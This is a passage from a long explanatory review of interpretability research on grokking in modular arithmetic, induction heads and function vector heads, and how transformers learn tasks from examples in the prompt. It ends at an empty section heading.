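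Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights gave the same result, though each used its own set of three or four frequencies. The researchers also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of data. Every network that was trained with weight decay and could solve held-out sums used some version of the method.

### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could measure how much it had depended on them earlier in training. They computed a restricted loss, keeping only these key frequencies, to see how well the trigonometric method worked on its own. They also computed an excluded loss on the training sums, removing the key frequencies to see how well the network did without that method.

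The network memorised its training data during the first 1,400 epochs. The excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was fitting its training sums without using the key frequencies.

During what the researchers call circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, training accuracy remained perfect and held-out accuracy remained poor. But the excluded loss rose, which means that the network increasingly relied on the key frequencies even for sums it had already memorised. The restricted loss began to fall. The sum of the squared weights also fell, which suggests that weight decay was driving the change.

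Held-out accuracy jumped during cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000), when weight decay removed most of what was left of the memorised answers. By then the network had built most of the trigonometric method over thousands of epochs, but on held-out sums the remaining memorised answers had outweighed it.

The researchers could identify the key frequencies only from the finished network, so they couldn't have used these measures to predict when the jump would come. The delay is not essential, because networks trained on 60 percent or more of the sums improved in held-out accuracy without a long wait and still learned the trigonometric method. Networks trained on 10 or 20 percent had still not grokked after 40,000 epochs.

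### Why training replaced the stored answers

The network already had a perfect score on its training sums, so it is not obvious why further training should change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it by the cost of large weights. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

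where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}$ is the error on the training answers, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the weight decay. Even when every answer is right, the network can lower its error by becoming more confident, which takes larger logits and usually larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If the network contains both a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one, training can lower the total by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the other.

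A memorising circuit has to store something new for nearly every sum added to the training data, so it needs larger weights as the data grows, while a general circuit already handles the new sums. The researchers tested this on addition modulo 113 with two kinds of network. They trained some on sums with random answers, so that these networks could only memorise, and others on a lot of data, which made them rely almost entirely on the trigonometric method. The weights needed to produce a logit of a given size grew with the number of training sums in the memorising networks but not in the others.

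There should therefore be a critical amount of data below which memorising is more efficient. The researchers predicted that a network which had grokked would go back to memorising if it continued training on a small enough part of the same data. They call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all the sums, continued training on subsets of various sizes, and tested them on the remaining sums. Below a certain subset size, accuracy fell sharply from near perfect to near zero, so a network can also move from computing answers to storing them. The strength of the weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy, as they had also predicted.

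Researchers expected that both circuits might survive near the critical training-set size. Of 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, at least six ended with clearly middling held-out accuracy (83 percent in one run). Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before reaching perfect accuracy. These networks appear to have mixed stored answers with the general method.

Efficiency alone does not explain the delay. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, Varma and colleagues found that grokking also required the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one. When both developed at the same speed, held-out performance improved immediately. The researchers do not know why the general circuit develops more slowly in real networks.

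Varma and colleagues' explanation also depends on weight decay, but networks sometimes grok without it. Gromov trained a network with one layer of neurons and no attention heads on modular arithmetic, using ordinary gradient descent without regularisation, and it grokked consistently when it had enough data. Regularisation made it grok sooner and with less data. The networks of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, never grokked without some form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself mildly favours efficient circuits, which would make their account incomplete but not wrong.

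Gromov's network is simple enough for him to write down weights that solve the task without any training. Each neuron adds two waves, $\cos A$ for the first number and $\cos B$ for the second, and squares the result:

$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2A + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)$$

The term $\cos(A+B)$ depends on the sum of the two numbers, as the method requires. Each wave has a random shift, chosen so that the wanted terms from many neurons add up while the others largely cancel. Training produced weights close to these, which is strong evidence that Gromov identified the method correctly.

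He also found rules that such networks do not learn. Nearly all of the $p^{p^2}$ possible tables of answers for a modulus $p$ are random, so a network can only memorize their entries. But even a short formula can be too hard to learn. For $n^3 + nm^2 + m$, accuracy on held-out inputs never rose above 1 percent, even with 90 percent of the inputs in training. Whether a network finds a procedure therefore depends on its design and training as well as on whether a short procedure exists.

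### Clocks, pizzas and a common method

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that some networks solve modular addition with a method they called the pizza, instead of the clock method that Nanda and colleagues had found. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) explains that both methods place the numbers on a circle. The clock then adds the two angles, while the pizza averages the two points, giving the midpoint of the line between them.

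The midpoint is useful because it lies on the line through the centre at half the sum of the two angles. All pairs with the same sum modulo 113 have their midpoints on the same line, so later parts of the network can read the answer from it. When two points are nearly opposite, their midpoint is close to the centre, where its line is hard to identify, so the pizza method needs other frequencies for such pairs. Zhong and colleagues found that training settings could determine which method a network learned, and that a single network could contain both.

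McCracken and colleagues argue that the two are versions of one more general method, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder leaves a set of possible answers, and only one number is in both sets. The theorem does not apply directly to 113, which is prime. But a neuron with a given frequency responds to numbers that lie close together on its circle, which also narrows down the answer. At frequency 14, the numbers 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53 lie next to one another, and the other frequencies pick out 37.

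This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that with $m$ frequencies chosen at random for a modulus $n$, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 113$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough for at least a 50% chance of a clear winner. The required number grows only logarithmically with the modulus, as did the number of frequencies in the trained networks.

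In networks without attention heads, replacing the neurons in every layer with simple waves kept accuracy at 100 percent. Deeper transformers required more complicated waves. The researchers could not explain why a network with one hidden layer and fixed inputs uses a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, while a network that is deeper or learns its own embedding uses only a few. Whether clocks and pizzas count as the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. The answer makes little difference to whether the networks compute or store sums, since both algorithms use the same steps for every sum.

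### Images, wrong answers and other rules

A network that produces images has also learned the method. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise, to add modulo 23. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received images of two handwritten letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. The researchers put each sum and its reverse either both in the training data or both in the held-out data, so the model could not answer a held-out sum by swapping the numbers in one it had trained on.

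With a single image for each letter, the model grokked, and its internal values followed the trigonometric identities at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. This evidence comes from reading the model's states, so it is less conclusive than the ablations of Nanda and colleagues. With 256 images for each letter, the model at first failed to grok, even when the researchers made it wider. It grokked after they added a layer, before the attention heads, that sorted the images into letters, and it reached 94 percent accuracy on held-out sums.

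Kim and colleagues also inserted a wrong letter, mixed with noise, into the picture at various steps of the 50-step drawing process. When they inserted it early, the model replaced it with the right letter. From step 20 onwards, the model only removed the noise from the wrong one. The regular frequency pattern inside the model broke down at about the same step, which suggests that the model computes the sum first and then uses the remaining steps to draw.

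In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ask why training produces waves. While the weights are still small, their changes depend mostly on simple statistics of the training data, such as how often each answer occurs with each pair of numbers. In modular addition, raising one number by one shifts all the answers by one, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts. In the researchers' simplified equations, each frequency therefore grows separately within a neuron. The random starting weights determine which frequency dominates, and weight decay shrinks neurons that grow too slowly.

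In a test on addition modulo 7 with 50 neurons, about half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93 percent of these. The theory also applies to other rules. For XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes 1 wherever their digits differ, it predicts patterns of plus and minus ones instead of smooth waves, and the trained network developed them. The approximation holds best early in training, so it better explains how the method starts to form than how it is completed.

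In another of their experiments, one network both computed and stored answers. They trained it on 80 percent of the sums modulo 113, but gave a tenth of these, about 1,020, random answers. Without weight decay, the network learned all the training answers, including the random ones, but failed completely on new sums. With a little weight decay, it got nearly all new sums right and still reproduced the random answers. No rule can produce random answers, so the network must have stored them as exceptions to a general method. With five times as much weight decay, it kept the general method but no longer stored the exceptions.

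### One modulus and 113 symbols

All of these networks handle only a small, fixed set of numbers, and a held-out sum is a new pair of numbers that each appeared in training. In the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues, each number occurs in 225 sums, about 67 of which would be in the training data, so the network had many examples from which to learn each number's place on the circles. It has no tokens for the numbers 113 or 200, and even if such tokens were added, it would have no learned angles for them.

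The modulus is also fixed, because it is built into the angles and output weights and the input has no place for a different one. Modulo 112, 100 + 50 is 38, but the network can only answer 37. Even though it has a real procedure, it would fail a transfer test for the same reason a pocket calculator would.

This network is also unusually easy to study because it does only one job, and the mathematics of that job was already well understood. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to decode it, and their measures of progress apply only to this task. Varma and colleagues expect a sharp switch from storing to computing only where the possible circuits fall into two groups, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, with nothing in between. A language model uses many circuits at once for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these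 probably vary widely in learning speed and efficiency.

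## Induction heads: a copying procedure that works on any text

The networks that learned modular addition can handle only the symbols and the modulus they trained with. Language models contain a procedure that applies much more widely. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found it in 2021 in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. When a token A that was followed by B earlier in the text appears again, the procedure raises the logit of B. They named the attention head that does the copying an induction head, by analogy with inductive reasoning, in which one infers from past cases of A followed by B that B will follow A again.

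### How two heads copy a token

Consider the text A B C A, in which each letter is one token. In an early layer, a previous-token head moves information about each token one position to the right. Every position then also holds a mark for the token before it:

| Position | Token | Mark for the preceding token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |

In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 4 from the current token, A, and its keys from the marks. The query matches the key at position 2, the only position with the mark A. The head therefore puts most of its attention there and copies the token there, B, to position 4. Without the marks, a query for A would match position 1, and the head would copy A.

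The procedure normally needs two layers because all the heads in a layer read the same vectors, before any of them has added its output. An earlier layer therefore has to write the marks that the induction head compares with its query.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares a model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the stage of training in which induction heads form. The later model was much better at completing the repeated name "Dursley" after its first few letters. It was worse at "Mrs Potter", where it wrongly predicted a "D" because both earlier uses of "Mrs" came before "Dursley".

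### Scoring heads on random tokens

To find induction heads in a larger model, researchers run it on a random sequence of tokens followed by an exact copy. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define a head's induction score on a sequence of $N$ tokens and its copy as

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1},$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. For A B C D E A B C D E, $N$ is 5 and the sum has four terms. They are the weights from the second A (position 6) to the first B (position 2), from the second B to the first C, from the second C to the first D, and from the second D to the first E. If these weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 3.2/4 = 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the positions so far would score about 0.14 on this sequence, and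 less than 0.001 on the sequences of 1,000 tokens that Bajaj and colleagues used.

If the tokens are random, the model can't be recalling the sequence from training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{50}$, or about $10^{235}$, sequences of 50 tokens, while a training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most $10^{13}$ passages of that length. The model may have stored which tokens usually follow A, but even a full table of token pairs, with 2.5 billion entries, would give the same prediction for A in every text. An induction head instead copies whichever token followed A earlier in the same text.

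An induction head uses the prompt as its lookup table, and the steps for searching it are learned in training and stored in the weights. Editing the prompt is therefore enough to make the head return F instead of B. For the athletes and their sports, by contrast, the entries are also in the weights, so changing one means changing the weights. The induction head only retrieves, but its procedure is general because what it retrieves does not come from the training data.

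Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested this generality by training a two-layer transformer without MLP layers on data they fully controlled. The training sequences had forms such as A 0 B 1 A, in which the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the numbers for labels. The right answer is the label that followed the matching image, here 0. The labels changed at random between sequences, so storing a fixed label for each image would not help, but the network might have memorised all 78,400 training sequences. Its accuracy first stayed at about 50 percent, as it guessed between the two labels present, and then jumped to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed. It also did well on 100 kinds of character and on pairs of labels that were not in the training data.

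### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, in which a model uses the prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Later researchers call this measure the token-loss difference.

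They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means the correct token gets about one and a half times the probability ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$). Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. Induction heads never formed in one-layer models, where the token-loss difference stayed small.

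This coincidence does not show that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that models may learn at this stage to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. They therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

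Training sets the mixing weight $\sigma(\alpha)$, which lies between 0 and 1. This change lets a single layer also do the work of the previous-token head. With it, the improvement also appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones, as predicted.

The strongest evidence came from ablating induction heads in small models without MLP layers, which removed almost all of the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads produce most of this difference as strong and causal for these models, but only medium for small models with MLP layers. They also rated it medium for large models, where it was only correlational because they had not ablated heads in their full-scale models. They supposed that large models contain a looser version of the same circuit, which matches tokens similar to A and predicts something similar to what followed them.

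Ablating one head at a time can also miss induction heads that matter. All eight second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' network behaved to some extent like induction heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other made almost no difference. The network reached 98 percent accuracy with the strongest as its only second-layer head, and also with only the other seven.

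### Ablations in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which have 8 and 20 billion weights. In one task, the model was given ten labelled examples and had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, like X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The researchers took the 1 percent of heads with the highest induction scores, about ten heads in Llama, and replaced their output with its average. In another version, they left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed an earlier label, line break or colon.

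| Accuracy on the repetition task | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Top 1 percent of induction heads ablated | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Only their induction pattern blocked | 65.3 | 72.1 |
| 1 percent random heads ablated | 85.9 | 86.9 |

Another task was to distinguish pairs made of a fruit and an animal, such as "grape shark", from pairs made of a piece of furniture and a profession. No example shared its first word with the test pair, so the model could not get the answer by finding an exact match and copying what followed. Ablating the 3 percent of Llama's heads identified as induction heads lowered accuracy from 99.4 to 69.4 percent, while ablating the same number of random heads lowered it only to 98.3 percent. This supports the idea of a looser kind of matching, but Crosbie and Shutova identified the heads only by their scores and did not trace the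 circuits.

To test plain copying, Bajaj and colleagues gave four families of models 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle, and averaged the results over 5,000 orders. Most of the models tuned to follow instructions gave their highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated one. In the Qwen model, this probability fell from 0.42 percent with only the top induction head ablated to 0.02 percent with 100 ablated. Ablating 100 random heads usually raised the probability. Llama showed hardly any preference for that word even before ablation.

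The scores are harder to compare across studies. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, whereas Bajaj and colleagues report an average of 0.34 for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Both studies used random tokens, but their sequences differed in length and number of repeats. These differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the scores are safer for ranking heads within one study than for measuring how much induction a model does.

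### Heads that carry the task

Predicting the 500th token better than the 50th is different from answering a question correctly after a few examples, which researchers call few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the two depend on different heads. Function vector heads produce a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as capitalising a word. To identify them, researchers record a head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer show the task, and insert the recorded average into the model while it processes this corrupted prompt. The head's function vector score is the resulting change in the model's score for the correct answer:

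$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p}\mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y].$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ is the head's output, $\bar{a}$ is its recorded average, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's score for the correct answer $y$.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 percent of heads by induction score with the top 2 percent by function vector score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. But function vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 percent of all heads. Ablating many induction heads may therefore also remove some function vector heads.

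Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy considerably. In models with over 345 million weights, however, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads for the token-loss difference. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from the choice of measure.

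The two kinds of head may still be related. In seven models from the Pythia family, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads first behaved like induction heads, but the researchers found no head that changed in the other direction. They suspect that copying is a simpler mechanism from which training develops the function vector mechanism. They also consider whether function vector heads combine induction with something else, but that would not easily explain why ablating those with low induction scores also hurt accuracy.

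### Applying induction to a pattern

Function vector heads may perform a more abstract kind of induction, according to Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama3-70B prompts with two complete examples of a pattern and a third to finish, for example "lamp seven lamp", "river chair river" and "cloud stone". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "cloud". No word occurs in more than one example, so an ordinary induction head has no earlier "stone" to match. The model was right 95 percent of the time on ABA and ABB patterns made of words drawn at random from the vocabulary.

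Yang and colleagues describe three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example and represent the third word by its role, A or B, depending on which earlier word it repeats. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the finished examples to predict that an A comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads fetch "cloud", the word with role A in the unfinished example.

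To test whether a head carries the role or the word, the researchers patched its output from one prompt into another. A suitable second prompt is "seven lamp lamp", "chair river river" and "stone cloud", which has the same words and the same answer, "cloud", but follows the pattern ABB. If a head carries the word "cloud", inserting its output into the first prompt should change nothing. If it carries the instruction to repeat the second word, the answer should move towards "stone". Patching had this second effect for a small set of heads in the early and middle layers. Ablating the heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while in the control condition the researchers had to ablate nearly all the model's heads to get the same result.

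A head's effect in the symbolic induction test barely correlated with its ordinary induction score ($r = 0.13$) but correlated strongly with its function vector score ($r = 0.82$). Symbolic induction heads and function vector heads therefore seem to be largely the same heads. They attend mainly to the last item of each example, which in Crosbie and Shutova's prompts is the label. Blocking attention from the final colon to those labels would disable these heads too, so the blocking experiment probably does not show that literal induction was responsible.

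Yang and colleagues argue that these findings are evidence against describing language models as approximate retrieval engines. The evidence is good for this task, since neither the words nor their combinations could have come from stored examples. But they studied only one model and two very simple patterns, and the heads' outputs still contained some information about the specific words. They conclude that the model only approximates the three-stage procedure.

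### More copying in training, and reused layers

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training that encourages them might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights on ordinary text, and others for the same number of steps on text mixed with short random sequences and their copies. The copies made up a shrinking share of the mixture during training. The two kinds of model scored about the same on 14 standard tests. On 19 simple tasks like capitalisation, the largest model did best when trained on ordinary text alone.

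In the two smaller sizes, the copied sequences produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers, but did not improve results. At 1 billion weights, the model trained on ordinary text had both stronger induction heads and better results on the simple tasks, so at this size the experiment is not evidence against a link between them. Ablating the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer lowered the score on the simple tasks by 19.5 percent for the model trained on ordinary text and by 14.5 percent for the model trained with copied sequences. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra training created redundant induction heads, which would make each one less important. Training on reversed copies, such as A B C followed by C B A, produced hardly any heads that copied backwards.

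How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on its architecture. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three designs on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary model with 36 layers and about 3 billion weights. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly copying its own layers. The third, a looped model, ran one block of eight layers twice. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from two heads that were already strong before the first copying. In all three models, ablating function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads, in agreement with Yin and Steinhardt. But when the researchers ablated a larger share of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the ordinary one, both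 in few-shot performance and in the token-loss difference.

Kapl and colleagues also trained small networks on sequences of eight labelled images followed by another that the network had to label. The labels stayed the same throughout training, so the network could either find the matching image in the sequence or memorise which label belonged to which kind of image. The ability to use the sequence rose early and then slowly declined, while memorisation improved. This is the reverse of what happened in modular addition, where a general method displaced the stored answers. The decline was smaller in grown and looped networks than in an ordinary 12-layer one, but the first two memorised less. When the researchers changed the labels in every sequence, which ruled out memorisation, all the networks reached almost 100 percent accuracy by using the sequence.

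## Learning a new task from examples in the prompt

An induction head returns a token that already occurs in the prompt. But people also give models a few solved examples of a task and then a new case whose answer the prompt doesn't give. A prompt might contain four film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and a fifth review without a label. A model that labels the fifth review correctly may have worked out from the examples how reviews and labels go together. Or it may have used the examples only to identify the task, since its training text contained many film reviews with verdicts.

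Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these two abilities task learning and task recognition. A model that only recognises the task uses the inputs and labels in the examples, but not the information about which label belongs to which input:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

Such a model would give the same answer if someone shuffled the labels among the four reviews.

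### Replacing the labels

Pan and colleagues used this difference to separate the two abilities. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights on 16 classification datasets, including sentiment, toxicity and topic. In one condition, the examples had their true labels. In another, the labels were random, so "The movie is great" might be labeled negative, and only task recognition could help. In a third, the researchers removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. They drew a new assignment for every prompt because they had found that models associate even "0" with negative sentiment.

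With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 percentage points above guessing after eight examples. Larger models and more examples added little to this. Small models mostly did worse with arbitrary labels than with random ones, but accuracy with arbitrary labels rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with arbitrary labels as with the true ones. Sewon Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that correct labels hardly matter, but they mostly tested models with up to 13 billion weights on 16 examples.

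The large models must have taken the new labels from the prompt. But two classes allow only two label assignments, so a model that already distinguishes good reviews from bad ones needs very little information from the examples. The experiment shows that a model can learn to pair classes it already distinguishes with new labels, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn a new distinction. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may map the examples back to concepts from training, which would be an advanced form of task recognition. Function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, could support either task recognition or task learning.

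Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities during training and found that they compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the models were at in-context learning. When the researchers combined two small models, the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

### A stored list of tasks or a general estimate

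Outsiders don't know what commercial models trained on, so some researchers train small transformers on tasks they generate themselves. In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues showed that transformers can learn several simple kinds of function from examples in the prompt, including linear functions that were not in the training data. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues found that changing the number of different linear functions in training affected which of two methods the transformer's answers resembled.

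Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe these methods in a form that also covers other tasks. Let $w_1, \dots, w_D$ be the $D$ functions used in training, $s$ the examples in the prompt, and $f_w(x)$ the prediction that function $w$ makes for a new input $x$. The memorizing predictor averages over the functions on its list, weighted by how probable the examples make each one. The generalizing predictor averages over every function that the researchers could have drawn:

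$$M(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p(w_d \mid s)\, f_{w_d}(x), \qquad G(x) = \int p(w \mid s)\, f_w(x)\, dw.$$

Suppose, for example, that training contained only two lines through the origin, with slopes 0.5 and 3, and that the prompt shows the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) from a new line with slope 2. Let the points have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Neither stored slope fits well, but 3 fits about 270,000 times better than 0.5. The memorizing predictor therefore relies almost entirely on slope 3 and predicts 9 for $x = 3$, when the right answer is 6. If slopes come from a standard normal distribution, the generalizing predictor is a form of regression called ridge regression:

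$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + 0.25} = \frac{2 + 8}{5 + 0.25} \approx 1.90.$$

It predicts about 5.7. More examples from the new line would move its estimate closer to 2 but would only raise the probability that the memorizing predictor gives to 3.

Both methods use the examples, and both can handle inputs that never occurred in training. The memorizing predictor is a lookup table of whole tasks, and once it has found the right one, it can apply it to any $x$. The researchers therefore have to hold out whole tasks, because testing on held-out inputs would not distinguish the methods.

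Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions, on labelled items, and on sequences of balls drawn from urns with different mixtures. For the urns, the memorizing predictor estimates which of the training urns the balls probably came from, while the generalizing predictor mainly counts how often each type of ball has appeared. In all three settings, the transformers' answers were close to one predictor or the other for most combinations of number of training tasks and training time. With few training tasks, the transformers matched the memorizing predictor, and with many, the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers, they first behaved like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one.

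The researchers explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The memorizing predictor is more accurate on the training tasks because it uses only the functions that occur in them, but it has to store each function, so its complexity grows with their number. Early in training, the simpler general method has the advantage. As training continues, evidence for the more accurate method accumulates until it outweighs the added complexity. If this explanation is right, adding tasks should delay the switch more than proportionally, and it did in the transformers.

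The resulting formula treats each answer as a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. With three adjustable parameters, it closely predicted the transformers' answers, including under conditions that the researchers had not used to set those parameters. But the researchers didn't examine the networks' weights, so the fit doesn't show that a transformer contains two separate circuits whose results it averages.

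The account may also explain why these networks, unlike those for modular addition, can move from a general method to stored tasks. Storing the answers did not improve accuracy on the training data in modular addition, but storing the tasks does here, so longer training can favour it.

A network can use more than two methods to learn from its prompt. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for each state depend on the state before it. A network could either identify which training chain had produced a sequence or estimate the next state directly from the sequence. It could do either using the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states, which gives four possible strategies. During training, the network went through several of them in turn, and its loss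 levelled off near the value expected for one strategy before falling towards the value expected for another.

### Functions held out from training

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, extended modular addition to a family of tasks, the functions

$$z = ax + by \pmod{29}.$$

Each pair of coefficients $(a, b)$ defines a task, so there are 29 × 29 = 841 tasks. A prompt contained up to 32 examples of one task, each giving $x$, $y$ and $z$ but not the coefficients. The researchers trained transformers on some tasks and tested them on others. They also held out some input pairs $(x, y)$.

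One held-out task had $a = b = 6$. For the input (3, 5), the answer is 6 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 48 ≡ 19, and for (2, 1) it is 18. A model with a stored list of tasks could use these examples to eliminate entries. The first example fits 29 pairs of coefficients, including (6, 6) and (1, 9). The second rules out all of these except (6, 6). For example, (1, 9) would give 2 + 9 = 11. If (6, 6) is not on the model's list, no entry fits both examples.

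He et al. found signs of two other methods, which don't need the coefficients. The simpler is ratio matching. The input (6, 10) is twice (3, 5), so its answer is twice 19, which is 38 ≡ 9. The formula gives the same answer, since 6 × 16 = 96 ≡ 9. Ratio matching works only if the new input is a multiple of an input in the prompt. One example covers 29 of the 841 possible inputs, and ten examples with different ratios cover 281, about a third.

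The other method, modular regression, combines examples. The input (8, 11) is twice (3, 5) plus (2, 1), though it is not a multiple of either example. Its answer is therefore 2 × 19 + 18 = 56 ≡ 27. The formula again gives the same result, since 6 × 19 = 114 ≡ 27. Two examples that are not multiples of each other are enough to answer all 841 inputs this way.

The number of training tasks largely determined whether a network could solve new ones. Six-layer transformers began to solve held-out tasks when training included at least 256 of the 841 tasks. At that point their accuracy on the training tasks fell, which suggests that they had stopped relying on a memorized list of those tasks. The ability to solve new tasks lasted with 512 training tasks, but with 256 it appeared and then faded as training continued, as in the intermediate cases of Wurgaft and colleagues.

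To see which method the networks used, He and colleagues tested them on every input for $a = b = 6$ and compared the results with those of ratio matching. After one example, the two-layer and four-layer networks both succeeded only on inputs that ratio matching can solve. After about ten examples, the four-layer network was nearly always right, even on inputs that ratio matching cannot solve, while the two-layer network still relied mainly on ratio matching. The four-layer network also did well when about 40 percent of the answers in a long prompt were wrong. A calculation from only two examples would fail whenever one of them was wrong, so the network must have used many.

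Both methods require multiplication modulo 29. In the two-layer network, an attention head arranged the numbers from 1 to 28 on circles by their logarithms, so that multiplying two numbers means adding their positions. For example, 2 is at position 15 and 3 is at position 19. These positions add up to 34, and subtracting a full turn of 28 leaves 6, which is the position of their product, 6. Networks trained on too few tasks to solve new ones lacked this arrangement.

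This evidence comes mainly from reading the network's internal states. Unlike Nanda and colleagues with their modular addition network, He and colleagues did not find clear signs of how the MLP layers add the examples together. The networks were also hard to train. The researchers could get them to learn only by giving every task equal weight in each training batch and using the same inputs for all the tasks in it.

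A network that solves the held-out tasks can use combinations of coefficients that did not appear in training, without any change to its weights. In that sense it is more flexible than the modular addition network, whose weights encode only one rule. But every new task has the same form and modulus as the hundreds of training tasks.

### Games without instructions

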